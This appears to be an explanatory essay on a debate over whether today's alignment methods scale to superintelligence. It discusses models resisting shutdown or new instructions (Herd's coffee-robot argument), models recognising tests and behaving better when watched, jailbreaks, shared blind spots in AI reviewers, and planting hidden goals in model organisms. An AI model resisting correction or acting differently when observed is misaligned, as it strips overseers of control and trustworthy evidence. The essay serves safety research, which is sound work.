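According to *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, an AI that people can use to write attacks on the safeguards of other models isn't aligned in the original sense. One commenter objected that someone developing a defence may need to write the attack first, so a well-motivated model should sometimes help. The author replied that a system meant to last indefinitely must be one that nobody can use to destroy it. Another commenter answered that the model doesn't have to provide all the protection, since governments could monitor dangerous AI development as they monitor nuclear weapons.

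The reader who raised the objection also asked for evidence that current methods would fail on more capable models, and suggested that each generation might hold its principles more deeply than the last. Someone else asked for evidence that the methods would succeed. The author conceded that the essay had not explained why each method would fail. This exchange is partly about who should bear the burden of proof, which no experiment can settle. There is a good case for asking developers to show that a technology is safe if it could cause irreversible harm, but placing the burden on them doesn't make their methods any more likely to fail.

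One commenter proposed a better distinction, which the author accepted, between local and asymptotic alignment. Alignment is local if it holds under conditions that researchers already know. It is asymptotic if there are grounds for confidence that the system becomes more reliably aligned as it does more work, including work on its own successors. This replaces a dispute about two kinds of system with a question about a trend. Leike's results from 2025 show a favourable trend over six months, though for models whose work people could still check.

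### Following instructions or sharing values

Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic already trains Claude to refuse or redirect some requests, so the company is not aiming only for obedience. The choice between intent alignment and value alignment becomes more important as systems gain power. Krueger gives the example of a translation app, which only has to translate what its user gives it. An agent that acts for someone without waiting for instructions has to understand that person's values much more fully. Krueger expects companies to move towards such agents because they are more useful, whether or not anyone can show that they are trustworthy.

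Herd still favours instruction-following as a first alignment target, but in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025) he describes several weaknesses. Training usually rewards a model for carrying out the latest instruction. A capable system with that goal would have a reason to block new instructions, just as Russell's coffee-fetching robot has a reason to avoid being switched off. Herd suggests a ranked list of standing orders: shut down if told to, stay open to new instructions, and only then pursue the task. He admits this feels like "a clumsy hack", though current models can handle ranked priorities fairly well.

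The system also has to know whom to obey. Herd asks what it should do if the person it obeys dies or is impersonated, or if a group gives it conflicting instructions. People have repeatedly jailbroken models by finding prompts that get them to ignore their rules, and a system trained above all to follow instructions might follow a stranger's. Even if the system obeyed perfectly, Herd's earlier worry about leaving fallible, selfish people in charge would still apply. Krueger adds that systems might end up serving institutions such as companies, which put profit ahead of people.

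One of Herd's readers argued that these problems will force developers to add value alignment sooner than Herd expects. Current models refuse harmful requests largely by reflex, and no list of forbidden actions will cover everything that people ask of a much more capable system. Such a system will have to weigh the consequences for others, which requires applying human values as well as knowing them. Herd accepted that developers might mix the two approaches, but he worries that a system with several goals and a memory could reason about how they fit together, remember its conclusions and end up with priorities that nobody chose.

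He therefore sees obedience as an intermediate step. A system that follows instructions well enough could help researchers work out how to build one that shares human values, and people could correct the obedient system during that work. This is close to Leike's plan, and it also depends on the early systems being trustworthy.

### Where the two sides part

Few people on either side claim that current methods would work unchanged on a superintelligence. Transformer reports that Leike, Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, all expect serious difficulty once models are well beyond human ability. The two sides disagree mostly about whether people can get safely from current models to superintelligence in small steps.

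The dispute is partly about time. The argument that success will carry over assumes that progress will stay gradual enough for developers to find and fix each new problem. The steady run of model releases supports this assumption. But Leike also wrote that AI had begun to automate AI research, and that faster progress might leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence. Measurements of how much AI speeds up its own development, and any sudden jumps in what new models can do, are therefore directly relevant to the dispute.

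Another part of the question is whether people could trust research done by AI. Leike reports that his team made little progress in 2025 on helping people supervise what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where nobody has a reliable way to score the answer. He thinks much of alignment research can avoid such tasks because researchers have found ways to measure progress. A reader replied that research involves small unscored judgements throughout, even in deciding what to plot on a graph, and that copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. Three reviewers who each miss 20% of errors would together miss only 0.8% (0.2³) if their mistakes were independent, but 20% if they all missed the same ones. Researchers could measure this overlap now by planting errors in finished work and recording which ones each model misses.

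The most difficult disagreement is about what we can infer from a model's good behaviour. Leike offers some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic's models improved mostly because they recognised when they were being tested. The company removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, and the resulting model was both less aware of being tested and better behaved. But this evidence comes from a model whose reasoning people could still follow.

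Hubinger wants researchers to create the harder case deliberately, by training a model to have a known flaw and then testing whether other methods detect and remove it. Such a model is called a model organism, after the fruit flies and other species that biologists study. He wants researchers to do this for goals that develop through long-term tasks, before such goals appear by accident. He also wants better interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because a model that can disguise its behaviour may not be able to disguise the computation behind it. If a team that didn't know about the planted goal could find and remove it, that would be better evidence that success carries over to superintelligence than another year of models shortening reports well.
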